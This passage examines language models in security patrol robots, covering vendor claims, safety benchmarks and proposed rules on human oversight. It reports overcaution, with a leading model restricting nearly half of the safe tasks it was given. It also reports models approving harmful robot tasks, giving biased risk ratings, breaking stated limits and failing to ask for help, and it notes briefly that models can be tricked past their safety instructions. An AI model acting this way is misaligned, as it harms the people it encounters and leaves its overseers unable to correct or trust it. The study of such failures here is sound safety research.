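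Newer systems use learned models for more of the work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two Google DeepMind models. One watches the scene, talks to people and plans the steps, and the other turns language and images directly into motor commands. The planning model can also trigger a stop when someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the company's feature for stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

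The fifth step therefore depends on how reliably it is enforced. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) propose, but do not build, a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the motors, including instructions from a human driver. It would ask a model whether each instruction violates a written set of rules, so it could make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it guards. Ordinary code that keeps the robot two meters from any exit does not rely on a model to interpret the scene, though it does need a correct map and accurate position sensors.

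A robot can also act differently in the same scene on different nights. Many language models pick at random among likely next words, so the same input can produce different sentences. Engineers can turn this randomness off, and the SayCan method doesn't have it. But the input still changes with the camera angle or a passing headlight, and the instructions change too. When Azeem and colleagues asked chatbots to rate the difficulty of robot tasks, about a fifth of the ratings were wrong. Also asking whether each task was acceptable reduced that share to about an eighth, and so changed what the models would let a robot do.

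### Which security robots use these models

Knightscope's Signals software connects the company's robots and cameras to its human staff. The company's *The Autonomous Security Force* describes seven levels of response. At the first three, which run without people, "AI agents" close routine alerts, robots move to the scene of an incident, and automated voice warnings play. Human analysts become involved at the fourth level, and only for events that the software passes on. Knightscope says that 90 percent of ordinary security alerts are noise and that its software disposes of them.

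These are the seller's claims, and they leave open whether any of the agents is a language model. Knightscope does not say that one is, and an "automated voice warning" could be a recording. The same web page describes Signals as the brain of the current service but also lists it among products under development. Knightscope's *ASF Brochure* promises that "every alert is verified", which fits the 90 percent figure only if checks by software count as verification.

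Robotic Assistance Devices (RAD) makes software called SARA that checks an alert against several camera views and past patterns, then speaks to the person through a loudspeaker. The product site, *SARA · Autonomous Security Intelligence*, calls the warnings "contextually appropriate", which suggests that the software composes them or at least chooses among them. If the warning fails, SARA can contact up to three parties at once, including the police. It "escalates to humans by exception". The trade magazine SDM reported that RAD's parent company announced its own vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, in August 2025. Security Informed reported that the parent company had built it for security work.

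RAD connected SARA to its patrol vehicle, ROAMEO, in July 2026, according to Security Today (2026). RAD's *The security officer that never sleeps* says that the vehicle changes its patrol route based on its assessment of threats, without human intervention. If SARA decides what counts as a threat, it influences where the seven-foot-tall vehicle goes, even though conventional navigation software may plot the path.

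| System | Speech | Flagging people or events | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightscope robots with Signals | Automated warnings, possibly recordings | AI agents close routine alerts | Robots move toward an event; the company does not say how |
| RAD's ROAMEO with SARA | Warnings suited to the situation | SARA checks alerts and contacts people | Route changes with the assessed threat |
| Hangzhou's traffic robot | A language model answers questions | Image-recognition software | Preset positions |
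| Texas A&M's robot dog (research) | Not its purpose | A language model interprets images | The robot plans its path from that interpretation |

By late 2026, companies were selling patrol robots with AI that talks to people and sorts alerts. There is much less evidence that a language model steers any patrol robot on duty. The clearest example of a language model directing a robot's movement is still the search-and-rescue robot dog at Texas A&M Engineering.

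The terms of one leading model would also discourage its use on patrol. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the information sheet for the planning model, tells users to exercise discretion in public environments and prohibits safety-critical uses where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Running a 400-pound robot among customers in a parking garage seems to be such a use. A city could ask its contractor which model the robot uses and whether the model's terms allow the job.

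### What the early tests found

Azeem and colleagues ran two experiments, neither with a physical robot. In the first, they gave unfinished sentences to two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B, and measured the probability of each ending. One began "I am a security patrol officer" and could end by rating a person's risk as low, medium or high. The researchers changed only the description of the person.

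Mistral assigned "high" an average probability of about 0.4. The probability was at least 0.5 for people described as Black, Arab, Palestinian, Muslim, Jewish or deaf, and lowest for people described as Japanese, British or European. GPT-3.5 assigned "high" a probability near zero for almost everyone, with the main exception being Iraqi people, at about 0.5.

As the researchers point out, no security guard should answer this question, because nationality and religion do not make someone a risk. The test shows the direction of a model's bias when it has no other information. A real robot would usually have more information, such as whether the person is trying car doors, but it might not have much more if it had only a dim picture of a man against a wall at 2 a.m.

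In the second experiment, four chatbots from December 2023 rated a list of tasks for a robot, 31 of them harmful. Microsoft's Copilot rated one harmful task acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four approved taking away people's mobility aids. Three rated it feasible for a robot to sort people entering a secure building into permitted visitors and criminals, which nobody can do by looking at them.

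Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails once, as an engineer would ground an aircraft over one failed part. Human guards would fail that standard too, so a buyer cannot use it to judge whether a robot is worse than the guard it replaces. They also ran each condition only once per model. The models they tested are now outdated, but the method is still useful.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests cover physical danger instead of crime. In the first version, Sermanet and colleagues generated scenes from photographs and hospital injury reports, then asked models whether an instruction was undesirable. They also tried putting a set of written rules, which they call a constitution, before the question. With the best set, the models agreed with human judgments 84.3 percent of the time. One of the generated rules told the robot not to assume the cause of a situation without enough evidence,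 which would have been useful in the garage.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It contains 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images paired with limits on what a robot could do. The three leading models of the time identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3 percent of written scenarios. On video, accuracy fell by 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, by 40 percent for GPT-5, and by less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the robot had stated limits, such as a maximum load, models broke them in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse.

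These gaps matter for patrol because patrol robots rely on cameras and have stated limits, such as staying clear of exits. In 2025, a firm that wrote "never block a stairway" into the model's instructions would have had little reason to rely on that instruction.

### Current models

The most recent test is also the closest to the problem of the sleeping man. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces and public places. Some tasks showed a single image and others a sequence of two to eight. The model had to choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, go ahead with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a human. The last two options applied only to sequences. To get full credit, the model also had to identify the danger and propose a workable next step.

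Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with full credit on 56.1 percent of single images and 61.5 percent of sequences, compared with 55.8 and 57.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The leading models almost never accepted a harmful goal (none of the cases for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1 percent or fewer for GPT-6 Astra), so the worst finding of 2023 no longer holds for them. They were more often too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 restricted or questioned 49.2 percent of the single-image tasks it could safely have carried out.

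The robot in the garage did not know whether the man had paid, and it should have asked. Refusing harmful goals would not have helped him, because "keep the garage safe" is a good goal. On test sequences where the model needed to ask a question, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to do so 11.1 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 7.8 percent. The open model Qwen3.5-35B failed 87.8 percent of the time, and MiMo-Embodied, a small model built for robots, failed every time. A firm that runs a small model to save money could therefore get a robot that hardly ever asks questions when it needs to.

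Cui and colleagues also removed parts of the input from five models. In the single-image tests, all five did better without the image than without the instruction. This is a bad sign for patrol work, where the instruction is the same every night and only the image changes.

The test has limits. Its images are AI-generated because staging accidents is dangerous. Another AI model graded the explanations and agreed with human graders about 93 percent of the time. Many tasks involve handling objects such as knives and liquids. Other tests resemble a garage even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that tests for robots remain concentrated in simulated households.

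None of these experiments measured how often a robot wrongly accuses someone of trespassing. Google DeepMind's newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer in one respect because it measures whether a model asks for human help when unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports large gains on related safety tests. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, points out that a good score does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A general test cannot include site-specific information such as the garage's payment records.

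People can also trick language models into ignoring their safety instructions, so error rates measured on ordinary inputs are a minimum.

### What the Policing Project proposes

The Policing Project's framework covers police robots, including drones, and would apply to a private firm's robot only if lawmakers extended it. Under its accountability section, lawmakers would list the permitted uses and limit the data robots collect. Police would record the purpose, type of incident and outcome of every deployment. They would normally announce in advance where a patrol robot will go and why, so residents could see whether some neighborhoods get robots and others get officers.

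The parts that bear most on language models concern control:

| Proposed rule | Teleoperated | Scripted | Model-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide where the robot goes and how it treats people | The driver decides | People chose the route and triggers, but nobody decides about the individual | The model decides unless a person approves the act |
| Only humans who identify themselves hold conversations through it | The operator gives a name and agency | The rule does not cover a one-way recording | The rule bars conversation but may miss a one-way order |
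| The robot logs commands automatically | The log shows each choice | The log shows the settings | The log shows little unless it includes the model's replies |
| An outside official audits its use | The auditor reviews encounters | The auditor reads the triggers | The auditor must also test the model |
| An independent body tests physical safety | Tests cover the machine | Tests cover the machine | Tests cover the machine but not its judgment |
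| The vendor can disable the robot or a feature | Works | Works | Works, and the vendor could switch off only the model |

The first rule lets a robot avoid obstacles by itself and lets an algorithm suggest where to patrol if a person makes the decision. Everything else requires "a reasonable degree of control" by a human operator. A footnote says that courts have probably not yet defined that degree and suggests looking to research on how people work with machines. Without a definition, a police department could claim that an employee with 40 robots on her screen has reasonable control.

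The line between navigating and deciding how to treat people also needs to be more precise. When the robot stopped at the stairs, the department could say it was only navigating. A workable rule would list the actions that require a human decision, such as following someone, stopping within a few meters of them, or standing in a doorway.

The rule on conversation is stricter. It covers two-way communication and leaves police free to make general announcements in an emergency. The order "You are trespassing, leave" is neither a conversation nor a general announcement, so a department could argue that a model may give it. A model may not ask "Are you all right, and did you pay for tonight?" because the question invites an answer, even though asking it would be better than ordering the person to leave.

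The ban on conversation protects people who might admit to an offense while chatting with a police robot, without realizing that the police are recording them. It also gives them a human to argue with, a named officer who can be asked to explain her actions later. Lawmakers could keep these benefits by requiring a human for any order, accusation or question about an offense. A model could still give directions, as one does in Hangzhou, or ask whether someone needs help and then connect them to a person.

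The Policing Project would also require vendors to support their marketing claims about safety and effectiveness with data. This may be its most useful proposal for buyers, and it works for every kind of robot. Knightscope would have to show how it arrived at its 90 percent figure and how many of the alerts its software closed were real. RAD would have to support its claim to remove 60 to 80 percent of false alarms.

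Letting the vendor disable a robot is a weaker protection, because the vendor would be acting against its own customer and might learn of a violation only from the news. The framework therefore also calls for a right to sue or an independent body that can compensate people. A right to sue would do little for the man in the garage if it required proof, as the Massachusetts bill does, that someone knowingly used the robot to restrain him.

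### The case for letting the model decide

Supporters of model-directed robots can point out that the alternative is a tired person on a night shift. A language model does not get frightened or lose its temper, and nobody needs to use force to protect it. It can switch to Spanish or Vietnamese during an encounter, which few guards can do. It leaves a record, whereas a guard's reasons for stopping someone are often only in the guard's memory. It also costs less than having a person watch every robot all night.

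There is little evidence on whether robots can calm tense situations. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a security firm near Columbus, Ohio, told 404 Media that they cannot, but she sells a competing service. Nobody appears to have compared robots with human guards on this. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, said that AI can perform "miserably" in situations outside its training data. Ambiguous situations are a large part of a guard's work.

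Supporters can point to the EmbodiSafety results, in which leading models err toward caution. A patrol robot that pauses to ask a question does less harm than one that gives orders. But in the test, calling a human means asking for help with a task, and a security robot that makes the same cautious choice may be sending armed officers to a sleeping man.

The same study roughly compared the models with people. Three human experts labeled 320 of the cases without seeing the answers, and their majority choice matched the reference response 94.0 percent of the time on single images and 91.7 percent on sequences. The best of the 16 models matched it about 73 percent of the time on both. The experts worked in robotics and had time to think, so the gap between a model and an ordinary guard is probably smaller. The results are still evidence that models do not yet judge such scenes better than people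 do.

Logging is an advantage if the log contains the right information. SRI, a research institute, has built language models into teams of mobile robots so that the robots can tell their operators about their work. In SRI's *Robot teams that talk to humans*, the technical director Han-Pang Chiu says that earlier robots "couldn't explain what they saw". Such explanations help an operator follow the work as it happens, but they are weaker evidence afterward.

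In RAD's sample incident report, SARA gets a motion alert at night, concludes from three cameras that a deer caused it, and closes the case in 42 seconds with a written narrative. If the software had mistaken a person for a deer, the narrative would repeat the mistake. An investigator could likewise read that a customer was a trespasser and have no images to check, unless the log also kept them.

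The savings are probably real, but the figures come from RAD, which sells the products. In 2024, according to Security Informed, RAD said that SARA could cut the cost of a monitoring center by more than 90 percent. The company has also claimed savings of 35 to 80 percent from its products overall. Savings this large are possible only if people review far fewer events, which weakens human control.

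### One supervisor and many robots

A person has meaningful control of a robot if she knows enough to judge what it is about to do, has time to decide, and can stop it before it does harm. She usually meets all three conditions when she supervises one robot over a live video feed, but meeting them is much harder with dozens of robots.

As a rough calculation, suppose one supervisor oversees 20 robots, and each robot meets 200 people in an eight-hour night. That makes 500 encounters an hour, or about one every seven seconds. If software closes 90 percent of them, as Knightscope says it does with alerts, the supervisor must review the other 50, with 72 seconds for each. RAD says on its product site that staff need two to four minutes to check and clear a false alarm. At that speed, one supervisor could review 15 to 30 encounters an hour, enough to cover 6 to 12 robots, assuming no breaks and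 no real emergencies.

Besides the problem of speed, the analyst sees only what the software shows her. In Knightscope's scheme, the automated warning plays at the third level and the analyst joins at the fourth, so she learns of a mistaken order only after the person has heard it. If the person obeys, she might never learn of it, as in Hangzhou.

Training a model to call for help more often does not solve this. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. It then called a human in 94 percent of the sequences that required one, but also in 55.6 percent of the cases it could have handled itself, up from 7.1 percent before training. In a control room, those extra calls would compete for the same 72 seconds. Reducing missed calls takes either staff time or attention, so a buyer cannot get all the advertised savings while keeping full supervision.

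The EU's oversight duties don't specify how many robots one person may supervise. A fixed ratio would be easy to enforce but crude, since ten robots in empty warehouses need less attention than two in a train station. Lawmakers could instead limit how many decisions a supervisor makes in an hour, and require the supervisor's approval before a robot orders a person to leave, accuses them of an offense, follows them, blocks their way or calls the police about them. Robots could sound fire alarms and give similar warnings without approval.

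The rule should also say what happens when nobody answers. If the robot goes ahead after 20 seconds of silence, a busy supervisor approves every unanswered request by default. If it moves on instead, a real intruder may gain a few minutes, but the firm has a reason to hire enough supervisors.

Supervisors can still start approving requests out of habit. If a supervisor's screen shows "man camping near stairwell" with a button marked "Approve", she will probably press it, because the description has already interpreted the scene for her. The screen should show the picture first, along with the garage's payment records for that night. An auditor could measure her control by inserting old cases whose descriptions are known to be wrong and counting how many she approves. If she approves nearly all of them, the model's descriptions are determining the outcome, whatever role the contract gives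 her.
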